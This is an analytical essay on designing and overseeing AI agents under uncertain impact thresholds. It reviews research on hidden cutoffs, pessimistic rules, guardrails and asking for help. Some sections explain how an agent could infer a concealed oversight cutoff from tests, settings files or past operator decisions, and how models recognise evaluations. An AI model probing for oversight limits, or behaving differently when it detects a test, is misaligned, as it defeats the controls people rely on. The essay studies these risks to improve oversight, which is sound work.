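With the dead zone, agents that never saw the limit ended up about as close to it as the agent that knew it. Li and colleagues rightly count this as a success, since they want agents to satisfy the limit without wasting effort. But the result is discouraging for a designer who hopes secrecy will keep an agent well back from the limit. The limit also applies only to the average, so individual runs can go past it even when the agent complies.

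With the standard model, agents exceeded the limit by 20% to 35% because they had misjudged it. Another method, RLSF, was too cautious. In the Goal task it incurred a cost of only 8.2 and earned about a quarter of the reward. Li and colleagues found that giving the standard model a stricter target reduced its true costs but sacrificed more reward than the dead zone did. All these experiments assume that the judgments contain no mistakes.

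Demonstrations reveal less about where a limit is. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) starts from recordings of experts carrying out a task safely, and points out that different sets of constraints can explain the same recordings. An expert who never goes past 30 may be obeying a limit of 30, or may have a limit of 60 and a task that needs only 30.

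With their method, the agent estimates how closely a situation resembles those in the recordings and doesn't try to recover the constraints. In unfamiliar situations, training pushes the estimated value of an action down toward the value of an action in the most similar recorded situation. The agent can still explore and find its way back to safety, but it has less reason to stray far from what the experts did. An agent that learned about impact this way would adopt the experts' safety margin without finding the limit.

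### Working it out from documents and past decisions

A language model agent may not need tests or feedback to find the cutoff. It might find it in the monitoring software's settings or in a message between operators, or narrow it down from records of past decisions. If operators approved plans with an impact of 48, 52 and 57 and rejected one with 63, the cutoff is between 57 and 63. Twenty past decisions on plans scattered at random between 0 and 100 narrow the cutoff to a range of about 10 units on average, and it takes about 200 to narrow it to one unit. Seven well-chosen tests can also narrow it to one unit, but the agent risks no penalties by reading old records.

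The agent can also reason from what the designer evidently wants. A designer who assigns tasks that need an impact of 45 presumably hasn't set the cutoff below 45. If the designer's risk analysis gives 70 as the lowest plausible threshold, the cutoff is probably somewhat below 70. People like round numbers, so 50 and 60 are good guesses. The agent is still guessing, but it has narrowed a range of 40 to 80 down to two candidates. If it considers them equally likely and the penalty is 70, it stops at 50 rather than 40.

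Documents and past decisions show only where the designer believes the threshold lies, and the designer may be wrong. A very capable agent might use its own knowledge of the systems involved to estimate the true threshold better than the designer can. The designer would then want to hear the estimate and correct the cutoff.

### Models that recognize a test

Current models already pick up much about how people check them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavior test, a review using the model's internal workings linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The share was about a third for three earlier Anthropic models. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model,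 voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of transcripts. That figure counts only suspicions the model put into words, so it isn't comparable with the other figures.

Developers also track whether models think about hidden grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about things like how it will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic also examined Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts for signs that the model was aware of a grader without saying so.

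None of these figures measures how well a model can guess a hidden limit, which is harder than noticing a test. They also don't show which way awareness of a test pushes behavior, and cheema complains that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of that effect. This matters when testing whether concealment works. If an unsure agent stops at 40 in an experiment, uncertainty may have held it back, or it may have recognized the experiment and be willing to go to 60 in real work.

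### Noise and a budget of crossings

Statisticians have a similar problem with leaks. Analysts check their findings on a holdout set, data kept aside for this purpose. Every check reveals a little about the set, and after enough checks a finding may fit it by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random variables and assigned labels by the equivalent of a coin flip, so no method could predict them more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst then used a holdout set of 10,000 records to help choose 500 of the variables. The resulting predictor appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on that same set.

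Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a predictor's accuracy, and the program works as follows:

1. It calculates the quantity on both the training data and the holdout set.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold T plus some random noise, it returns the training result, which the analyst could have calculated anyway.
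3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with some noise added, takes one unit from a budget B, and draws new noise for the threshold.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer within the budget is close to the truth about the wider population, even if the analyst bases each question on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

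The guarantee requires the records to be independent draws from one population. Under its formula, keeping 1,000 answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence takes about 1.7 million records per unit of budget. The experiment succeeded with 10,000 records, but it used settings that the proof doesn't cover.

The noise protects the holdout data, while the threshold T is an ordinary setting that the analyst is free to know. A cutoff is harder to hide than a record, because it affects every answer, whereas each record has only a tiny influence on an average over thousands. Suppose a designer adds a new random error between −20 and 20 to a cutoff of 60 in each episode. An agent that knows this range and repeatedly works at 60 will be penalized about half the time, and it can calculate the cutoff from that rate. After 100 episodes its estimate will typically be off by about 2 units, and after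 400 by about 1. The noise increases the number of tests needed from seven to hundreds, but the agent still eventually finds the cutoff.

The budget carries over better. The same paper describes a simpler program, SparseValidate, that answers only yes or no and limits both the number of questions and the number of times the answer is yes. The proof that it works counts the possible sequences of answers. If an agent runs m tests and at most B of them bring a penalty, the results can come out in only

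1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 + …

ways, where the sum ends with the number of ways to choose B tests out of m. The agent cannot tell apart more possible cutoffs than that. With no limit on penalties, seven tests have 128 possible outcomes. If the agent can afford only one penalty, they have eight, which leaves a range of at least 12.5 units in the worst case. For a cutoff between 0 and 100, the count gives

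| Crossings the agent can survive | Tests needed to find the cutoff to within one unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| no limit | 7 |

A strict budget is therefore far more effective than a slightly looser one. If the designer permanently withdraws the agent after its second crossing, the agent can survive only one, so to find the cutoff precisely it has to test upward one unit at a time. This search is also safer for everyone else because it goes at most one unit past the cutoff, whereas the halving search went to 75 on its second test.

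The budget has to cover all copies of the agent that share what they learn, since otherwise a hundred copies could each try a different level. The budget limits only what the agent learns from penalties, so an agent could read the cutoff in a settings file without using any of the budget.

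## What an agent learns from having survived

An agent can cross a catastrophe threshold only once, so it can't test the threshold repeatedly as it could a penalty. Until it crosses, it can learn from its own actions only that it has come this far without a catastrophe. Whether this justifies going further, as the agent and its operators will both be tempted to think, depends on what else they are unsure about and on how soon a catastrophe follows the act that causes it.

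### Reaching 20 and staying there

Assume for now that crossing the threshold causes immediate harm. An agent that reaches 20 unharmed then knows that the threshold lies above 20, and each possible value above 20 becomes more likely than it was before.

The agent that loses all its gains plus a further 60 in a catastrophe started out believing that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and planned to stop at 20. It still stops when it gets there, even though its estimate of the average threshold has risen from 50 to 60. If it went on to 30, it would have a 1 in 8 chance of crossing the threshold and ending up with −60. On average it would be left with 18.75, which is less than the 20 it already has.

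The stopping rule already accounts for survival, because the hazard rate at 20 is conditional on the agent having reached 20 safely. Surviving shows that the levels the agent has already passed are safe, but it doesn't make the next unit any safer than the agent had expected.

A revolver with one bullet in six chambers works the same way if nobody spins the cylinder between shots. The chance that it fires is 1 in 6 on the first pull of the trigger and, if it hasn't fired yet, 1 in 5 on the second and 1 in 4 on the third. Each survival rules out one chamber, which makes the next pull more dangerous.

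If the same fixed threshold applies to every episode, an agent also learns no more about it from a thousand safe episodes at an impact of 20 than from one. Similarly, Décamps and colleagues point out that their planner learns nothing more about the tipping point until its reserve falls to a new record low.

### When the agent is also unsure of the odds

Survival can make an agent bolder if it doesn't know which distribution the threshold comes from. Let impact run to 200, and suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100 or somewhere between 0 and 200, with all values in each range equally likely. It would survive at 50 half the time in the first case and three quarters of the time in the second. Having survived, it should raise the probability of the wider range to

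0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 60%.

The next unit of impact has a 1 in 50 chance of causing the catastrophe if the narrow range is right, and a 1 in 150 chance if the wide one is. The hazard rate would be 1.33% at even odds, but is 1.2% at the revised odds.

Learning from survival changes an agent's behavior less than one might expect. With a further loss of 60, an agent that revises its odds on which range is right stops at 36.7, while one that keeps the odds even stops at 34.2. The first agent knows in advance that it will revise its odds, so it plans from the start to stop at 36.7. An agent that dislikes not knowing which range is right would behave differently from both.

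The effect is much larger when the threshold could lie in either of two widely separated ranges. Suppose it is equally likely to be between 20 and 40 or between 80 and 100. The same agent stops at 20, because going on to 80 would leave it with only 10 on average. But if an accident or a careless operator carries it to 40 and nothing happens, that rules out the lower range, and the agent can continue to 80 without risk.

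If the further loss is 30 instead of 60, going to 80 is worth 25 on average, so the agent deliberately passes through the dangerous stretch to reach the safe stretch beyond, despite an even chance of causing the catastrophe. The hazard rate here falls to zero between the two ranges, whereas Liski and Salanié assume that it never falls when they derive a single stopping point. Anyone who relies on their result for a real system should check whether the system's hazard rate might fall somewhere.

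### Clean records and near misses

An agent learns more from a clean record when the danger depends partly on chance. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies people who use new equipment to find out whether its failure rate is high or low. Every period without a failure is evidence that the rate is low, even if nobody tries anything new. If the failure rate is either 10% or 1% per step, and both are equally likely at first, ten steps without a failure raise the probability of the low rate to 72%.

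Engineers use this kind of reasoning to put self-driving cars on the road in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the "confidence bootstrapping" of Bishop and colleagues, in which early deployment limits the risk and safe operation during it supports stronger predictions for the next stage. The predictions are deliberately conservative.

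Evidence from one stage counts toward the next only if conditions are no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) makes this assumption explicit. An assessor who has watched a car drive through autumn and winter without a failure has to state a probability that spring and summer are at least as safe. That probability then enters the calculation of how confident the assessor can be about the new season. With an impact limit, safe runs at 20 can support more runs at 20, but the assumption fails in the case that matters, when the limit rises to 25, because the higher impact can't be safer if the danger is a threshold somewhere above 20.

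People often infer too much from a clean record. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman examined how NASA had judged the risks before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The 24 earlier shuttle flights were too few to show which estimate was right. If the true risk was 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely should have raised the probability of the managers' figure from 50% to only 56% after those flights.

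Those flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, on one flight to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was "a clue that something was wrong". Because nobody understood why it varied from flight to flight, officials could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

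Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that the standards for approving shuttle flights had gradually become less strict, because people accepted a risk more readily once a shuttle had flown with it and returned. Operators who raise an agent's allowance after every success could become less strict in the same way. If an agent reaches a level of 48 and several systems nearly fail, its survival shows that 48 was below the threshold, but the near failures suggest that the threshold is close. An agent or operator that records only whether a catastrophe happened loses the evidence from near failures, which is more useful.

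### A planner that learns about the climate

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) puts a learning planner into a numerical model of the climate and the economy. Past some unknown threshold, the climate system shifts abruptly and irreversibly. The planner learns more about where the threshold lies by observing how the system responds in each period.

The possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax, increasingly so over time. It lowers the peak warming the planner allows by up to 0.5°C, but the planner doesn't stop emitting. Different kinds of tipping also lead to qualitatively different policies beforehand, because the planner takes into account what would happen afterwards.

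This planner finds out immediately if it has crossed the threshold. Liski and Salanié object that real planners seldom do, and give the climate as an example. Greenland's ice sheet may have a critical temperature beyond which it is bound to melt, but the melting would take a long time to become obvious. The world could already have passed that temperature without anyone knowing. Similarly, if an AI agent has weakened an institution or introduced a flaw into software that many others rely on, the damage may not appear until months later, and in the meantime the agent looks like one that has survived.

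### Catastrophes that arrive late

Liski and Salanié therefore separate the moment a planner triggers a catastrophe from the moment it occurs. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. The first crack is the trigger, and the skater can still turn back until the ice breaks. But unlike a skater who hears the crack, their planner can't observe the trigger, only whether the catastrophe has occurred.

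At any time, then, there is some probability that the planner has already triggered a catastrophe that hasn't yet occurred. Liski and Salanié call this the legacy of the past. Going further increases it, and quiet time reduces it. They assume that a triggered catastrophe has the same chance of occurring in every period, however long it has been pending. If the legacy is λ now, the average delay is d steps, and the agent goes no further, then after t quiet steps the legacy is

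λe^(−t/d) / (λe^(−t/d) + 1 − λ).

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of having already crossed the threshold, and the average delay between crossing and catastrophe is ten steps. After ten steps without a catastrophe, the chance that it has crossed falls to about 8%. The table shows how much this estimate depends on knowing the delay.

| Quiet steps | Average delay of 10 | Average delay of 100 | Either one, equally likely at first |
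|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| 20 | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 13% | 7% |

Fifty steps without a catastrophe are almost conclusive evidence that the agent had not crossed the threshold before they began if the average delay is known to be ten steps, but rather weak evidence if it might be a hundred. With a new kind of technology, nobody is likely to know the delay well.

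The legacy also depends on how fast the agent reached its current level. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and the average delay is ten steps. An agent that jumps straight to 20 has a legacy of 20% when it arrives. If it climbs one unit per step, its legacy on arrival is about 10%, and if it takes ten steps per unit, about 1%. The chance of crossing the threshold is 20% in all three cases, so climbing slowly doesn't prevent a catastrophe, but it leaves more time for one to occur before the agent goes much further. An agent that climbed slowly and is still unharmed at 20 therefore has better evidence that it is safe.

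Delay changes the stopping rule as well. With g(x) as the gain from another unit of impact, h(x) as the hazard rate and D(x) as the loss, the agent stops where

g(x) = k[(1 − λ)h(x)D(x) + λD′(x)].

The first term in the brackets is the danger of triggering a catastrophe, which exists only if the agent hasn't already triggered one. In the second term, D′(x) is how much worse the catastrophe would be with one more unit of impact in place when it occurs. The factor k reflects that a delayed loss counts for less. It equals 1/(1 + rd), where r is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. With a delay of ten steps and a discount rate of 1% per step, k is 0.91. With no delay, the legacy is zero, k is 1, and the formula reduces to the earlier stopping rule.

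### When bad news makes an agent go further

A planner's response to its legacy depends on two levels of impact, which we can call the exploring level and the bracing level. The exploring level is where it would stop exploring if it knew that it hadn't triggered a catastrophe. The bracing level is where it would want to be if it knew that one was on its way.

Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers cases in which the exploring level is the lower of the two and the planner starts below both. The exploring level is lower when the damage depends little on where the planner is when the catastrophe occurs, so that pulling back would achieve little. The planner's impact then rises to a stopping point between the two levels and never falls. The higher the legacy at that point, the higher the stopping point. The planner expects to lose its opportunities anyway and uses them while it can, which Liski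 and Salanié call fatalism.

They illustrate it with a pandemic in which too many infections could cause the health system to collapse. With their numbers, a planner that cares mostly about the economy would stop infections at 50 if it was sure it hadn't triggered a collapse, and would let them rise to 110 if it was sure it had. In a second example, a planner decides how much carbon to emit in total. If little can be done to limit the damage and the legacy is above a critical value, the planner never stops emitting, which makes the catastrophe certain.

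The same thing can happen with an AI agent. Suppose it takes over at an impact of 20 from a careless predecessor, which may already have crossed the threshold. If the predecessor didn't cross it, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100. The catastrophe costs the agent a fixed 100 units and ends its work, but it keeps its gains, and it doesn't discount the future. It has two serious options:

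- If it stays at 20, it has 20 units and loses 100 with probability λ, which leaves it with 20 − 100λ on average.
- If it goes quickly to 100, it makes the catastrophe certain but collects all 100 units before it occurs, which leaves it with 0.

The agent stays where it is if the legacy is below 20% and goes to 100 if the legacy is higher. With a legacy of 40%, staying would leave it with −20. The agent does care about the catastrophe, which would take away as much as it could ever gain, but it goes to 100 because it may well suffer that loss whatever it does.

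Time without a catastrophe makes this agent more careful. Suppose the average delay before a catastrophe is ten steps, and the agent's legacy, the probability that it has already triggered one, is 40%. If its operators can hold it at 20 for ten steps and nothing happens, the legacy falls to just under 20%, and the agent then prefers to stay. It wouldn't choose to wait on its own, because the catastrophe might occur before it had collected anything more. The most dangerous period is therefore right after a scare, when the agent has the most reason to think that it's too late.

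### When it makes an agent retreat

The second theorem covers the opposite case, where damage rises steeply with the level of impact at the time, so the bracing level is below the exploring level. In this case, a higher legacy makes the planner more cautious. If the legacy is high enough, the planner pulls back to limit the damage, then returns if nothing happens.

Suppose an agent at an impact of 20 has a legacy of 20%, and the average delay is again ten steps. If a catastrophe occurs, the agent loses 10 units for every unit of impact in place at the time, so retreating to 5 would reduce the loss by 150 units. The retreat forgoes 15 units of gain every ten steps. The catastrophe has a 12.6% chance of occurring within the next ten steps, so retreating for that long saves 19 units on average, which is more than the gain forgone. If no catastrophe occurs in those steps, the legacy falls to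 8%. Ten more steps at 5 would save only 8 units on average, less than the 15 forgone, so the agent goes back to 20.

In the theorem, a planner that has been past its exploring level returns to its previous record and goes no further, while one that hasn't been that far ends up at the exploring level. The theorem assumes that the planner never chooses to trigger the catastrophe for certain, and that its final level is below the one it would choose if there were no catastrophes. Under these assumptions, the legacy affects how far and how long the planner retreats but not where it ends up. In Liski and Salanié's pandemic example, a planner that cares mostly about preventing deaths starts with infections at 230 and imposes a complete lockdown. The lockdown lasts longer if the legacy is 90% than if it is 10%, but infections eventually return to 230 in both cases.

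In this model, once the planner has triggered a catastrophe, retreating can make it less damaging but cannot stop it. Some slow-moving parts of the climate, however, may stay intact if temperatures pass the threshold but fall back soon enough, which would be another reason to retreat early.

Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why similar countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable, while Finland and Norway acted early to suppress the virus. This interpretation fits the theorems only loosely. A high legacy makes a planner more permissive only under the first theorem. Infections never fall under that theorem, so it doesn't account for a country that reduces them.

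An AI agent can retreat only if it can also undo some of its impact. It can shut down processes it has started or give back resources, but it can't recall information it has published. An agent that can't undo anything can at best stop where it is. Operators who suspect that their agent has already crossed the threshold should consider what it could still do before telling it so. The warning may make the agent pull back if it can reduce the damage and has a stake in doing so, but may send it to 100 if it can't.

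## Giving the agent a pessimistic belief about the line

A designer can tell the agent everything anyone knows about the true threshold, rather than using a lottery or a secret to make it unsure of the cutoff. The designer then has the agent handle the remaining uncertainty by acting as if the threshold were near the low end of the plausible range. This method has no secret to leak, and the designer doesn't have to choose a number for every task, because how far the agent goes depends on what it knows about each one.

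### Three cautious rules

An agent can be pessimistic in at least three ways:

- Under a worst-case rule, it plans as if the threshold were at its lowest plausible value. If the threshold could be anywhere from 40 to 80, the agent stops at 40.
- Under a chance cap, it goes no further than the point where its chance of crossing the threshold reaches a fixed limit, such as 1%.
- Under an ambiguity-averse rule, it is unsure which odds are right, and gives extra weight to the ones that are worse for it.

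All three differ from increasing the agent's loss in a catastrophe. The table compares a 1% cap with an additional loss of 335 units, for the agent that loses all its gains in a catastrophe and weighs each step's gain against the expected loss. The additional loss is set so that both methods give the same result in the first row.

| Belief about the threshold | 1% cap: stop | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of 335: stop | Chance of catastrophe |
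|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, centered on 60, standard deviation 10 | 37 | 1% | 37 | 1% |
| Normal, centered on 60, standard deviation 1 | 58 | 1% | 57 | 0.07% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100 | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0% |

As the agent learns more about the threshold, its margin under the cap shrinks from 23 units to about 2. This is sensible if what it has learned is true. But the cap is also a known limit, and the agent goes right up to it. In the second row, it accepts more than ten times the risk for about one more unit of impact. In the third row, the cap lets it do almost nothing.

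The smaller margin may also be too small for other errors. If true impact is 5% higher than the reading, an agent at a reading of 57.7 has a true impact of 60.6. The agent's belief therefore has to include uncertainty about the measurement. With a standard deviation of 3 for measurement error and 1 for the threshold, the cap stops the agent at about 53.

The cap must also apply to all the agent's steps together, not to each one separately. An agent that reaches 37 without causing the catastrophe and then takes a new 1% risk goes on to 39. After ten such rounds it reaches 47, and after 69 it reaches 60, with a 50% chance of having caused the catastrophe.

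A cap can restrain an agent with little at stake, which is a clear advantage. In an earlier example, the threshold was between 40 and 80, and an agent that kept its gains but faced a penalty of 50 went to 100. A worst-case rule wouldn't stop it, but a 1% cap would hold it at 40.4. The agent doesn't need to care about the catastrophe, as long as the designer can make it obey the cap.

### When the odds themselves are in doubt

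Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the threshold is equally likely to come from a uniform distribution over 0 to 100 or one over 0 to 200. If crossing it brings a further loss of 60, an agent that averages over the two distributions stops at 36.7, while one that judges each plan by the worse distribution stops at 20.

Economists also use a rule that falls between these two. The agent applies a function f to its expected payoff under each distribution, then averages the results. The function is curved so that low payoffs count for more. With f(v) = −e^(−v/10), the agent stops at about 27, as if it thought the narrow range three times as likely as the wide one. Even the most averse agent accepts a 20% chance of catastrophe if the narrow range is right, because it is pessimistic only about which distribution applies and adds no extra caution about the risk within that distribution.

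Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, apply the curve directly to the outcomes before and after tipping. If h is the chance of tipping in the next period, V₀ the value of the future without tipping and V₁ its value afterwards, their planner values the future at

f⁻¹[(1 − h)f(V₀) + h f(V₁)].

It treats ordinary risks, such as yearly variations in temperature, without this extra aversion, because it knows their odds well.

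Suppose f is the square root, V₀ is 100 and V₁ is 0. With a 10% chance of tipping, an ordinary planner values the future at 90 and the averse one at 81. Another percentage point of risk lowers the ordinary planner's value by 1 and the averse planner's by about 1.8, so aversion makes it more careful. But if the chance of tipping is already 90%, the averse planner values the future at only 1, and another point lowers that by only about 0.2. Lemoine and Traeger likewise find that aversion to ambiguity can strengthen or weaken caution.

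In their climate simulations, the possibility of tipping raised the best current carbon tax by around 40%. Aversion to ambiguity, which makes the planner more pessimistic about the odds, added only slightly to that increase. In *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) again found only a small increase from ambiguity aversion.

### Doubting what the designer meant

An early use of worst-case planning in AI research concerned the designer's wishes rather than a physical threshold. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer writes a reward for a robot with certain terrain in mind, such as grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer forgot. If it takes the written reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

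Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that produces good behavior in the training environment. If her true wishes are w, the chance that she writes a reward r is proportional to

e^(β × value under w of the behavior that r produces in training),

where β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. The training environment contains no lava, so a true reward that punishes lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The robot draws a sample of rewards that fit, and takes the route that does best under the worst of them.

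Worst-case planning is essential here because a robot that maximized its average reward over the sample would act exactly as if the average were the known truth.

In simple grid worlds, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it received 50 numbers describing each patch of ground, but no label for lava. It still did well when the designer's reward was based directly on these numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into the three familiar types, since the classifier could easily mistake some of the lava for the target.

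The worst case depends on where each possible reward sets its zero. Suppose route A is worth 5 and route B is worth 3 under one possible reward, while A is worth 1 and B is worth 2 under another. The worst case is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot takes B. Now add 10 to both values under the second reward. This doesn't change which route the designer would prefer, but the worst cases become 5 and 3, and the robot takes A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each reward relative to a reference point. If this is the robot's starting position, the robot stays put when it is very unsure. In their tests, the average conditions of the training environment worked best as the reference point. For an impact limit, the natural reference point is doing nothing.

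The robot also avoids good surprises, so it would go around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it goes around lava. Similarly, an agent whose designers tested it only up to an impact of 30 might avoid anything beyond 30, however useful. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares using the worst of 100 sampled rewards with subtracting 100 times the variance of the reward in each place. Subtracting the variance can penalize good surprises more. If a place is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, its worst case is 0, but its variance is 25, so the variance method lowers its value by 2,500. A robot using that method would go far out of its way to avoid the place, even though it is harmless.

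### Avoiding whatever has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend worst-case planning to dangers that nobody has thought to describe. Their agent has a list of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. At every step, the agent

1. adjusts the weight of each model to fit the evidence
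2. takes the models in order of weight until together they cover more than a share β of its belief
3. finds the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models
4. decides whether to let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action instead.

The agent is more likely to turn to the mentor when the mentor might do much better, and always does if every plan is worth zero in the worst case.

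The main safety theorem concerns any event that hasn't happened yet, such as impact passing 50. The event must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect, but the designer doesn't have to describe it or even think of it. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (cw),

where w is the agent's initial weight on the true world-model and c is the weight of an altered copy of that model, relative to the original. In the copy, everything is the same until the event happens, and after that the reward is zero forever.

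The proof depends on this copy. Until the event happens, the copy and the true model make identical predictions, so no evidence can favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the copy probably stays among the models that the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event immediately is then worth zero in the worst case, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 0.1, the agent needs a β of 0.99999 for the theorem to guarantee a 99% chance of safety. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could first watch the mentor for a while, which would raise its weight on the true model. If w rises to 50%, a β of 0.9995 is enough.

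A sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind goes no further than its mentor has gone, instead of choosing a stopping point based on its best estimate of the threshold. If the mentor has gone to 40, the agent stays at or below 40 until the mentor goes further, whether the threshold is at 45 or 90. It also treats good and bad novelties alike. A first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as a first catastrophe, so the mentor has to make the breakthrough.

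Even so, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches its mentor's, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor with familiar actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin, where heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

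These results describe what happens in the long run and don't guarantee how soon it happens. The agent also needs so much computation that nobody could build it except with a very simple list of models. Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### A cautious guardrail

A designer can also leave the agent unchanged and put the pessimism in a separate guardrail that rejects dangerous actions, so the agent itself doesn't have to care about the danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee of experts when one of them is right but you don't know which. The majority may overlook a danger that the right expert sees. If you trust whichever expert predicts the most harm, you never underestimate the true risk, but you may reject every action. The guardrail therefore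 uses the most pessimistic prediction among only those theories that remain plausible.

Suppose four theories about the threshold give different chances of harm at an impact of 50.

| Theory | Weight given the evidence | Chance of harm at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 4% |
| C | 8% | 30% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 6%. The guardrail keeps a theory if the theory's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the likelier ones. It then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. With α at 0.1, it keeps only A and B and puts the risk at 4%, which is less cautious than the average. With α at 0.05, it also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 30%. With α at 0.01, it keeps all four, and the estimate is 90%.

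Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory. The true chance of harm then never exceeds the guardrail's figure. For 95% confidence and an initial weight of 1%, α must be below 0.0005, so the guardrail has to keep even very unlikely theories.

Another result applies when observations are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. The guardrail can then use the single theory with the highest product of weight and harm, which is C in the example. With enough data, that theory's estimate of the risk is at least as high as the true risk. The proof doesn't show how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on what it does.

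Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The agent has at most 25 turns to earn as much as it can, but the machine explodes if a single reward is too high, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average over theories.

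A guardrail with access to the true theory also let many agents set off explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. The risk accumulates because each turn is a new gamble. If every action carried a 10% risk, 93% of agents would set off an explosion within 25 turns.

The agent might also look for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, just as it might look for loopholes in an impact measure. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, especially if the guardrail is a neural network. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has less reason to look for such actions, because it uses the pessimistic estimate to choose its own plans.

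### How pessimistic to be

In each of these designs, someone has to choose how pessimistic the agent should be, and nobody has a principled way to find a level that keeps it safe without making it useless. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Gaskett, who found that always planning for the worst did more harm than good. Zuo and He's pessimistic variant reduced violations but also earned less reward.

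A single cap may not suit every situation. Suppose a task requires an impact of 20. An agent that thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 needs a cap of 20% to do it. If the agent later believes the threshold is around 60, with a standard deviation of 10, the same cap allows an impact of up to 52, though the task needs only 20. A 1% cap would let the agent do the task very safely under the second belief, but would prevent it from doing the task under the first.

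More caution can even be a mistake. An agent might find a button connected to nuclear weapons. Its designer would want it to leave the button alone if pressing it launches the weapons, but to press it at once if pressing it cancels a launch. The agent needs to find out what the button does, or ask someone who knows, because no level of pessimism can settle which action is right.

### Asking for help

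An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to treat everything unfamiliar as off limits. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when asking for help is enough to avoid catastrophe. In each of a long series of situations, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances. The aim is to be almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

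The agent must be able to apply the mentor's answers to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if it copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance d from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times d. They call this local generalization.

It isn't enough on its own. The first theorem shows that an agent that asks in only a vanishing share of situations is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In the proof, the situations lie on a line divided into many short sections. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent work out the right action in the others, so it has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked. With L at 1, a million decisions, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, each wrong guess adds at most 0.005% to the risk, but the agent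 makes about 450,000 of them and has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

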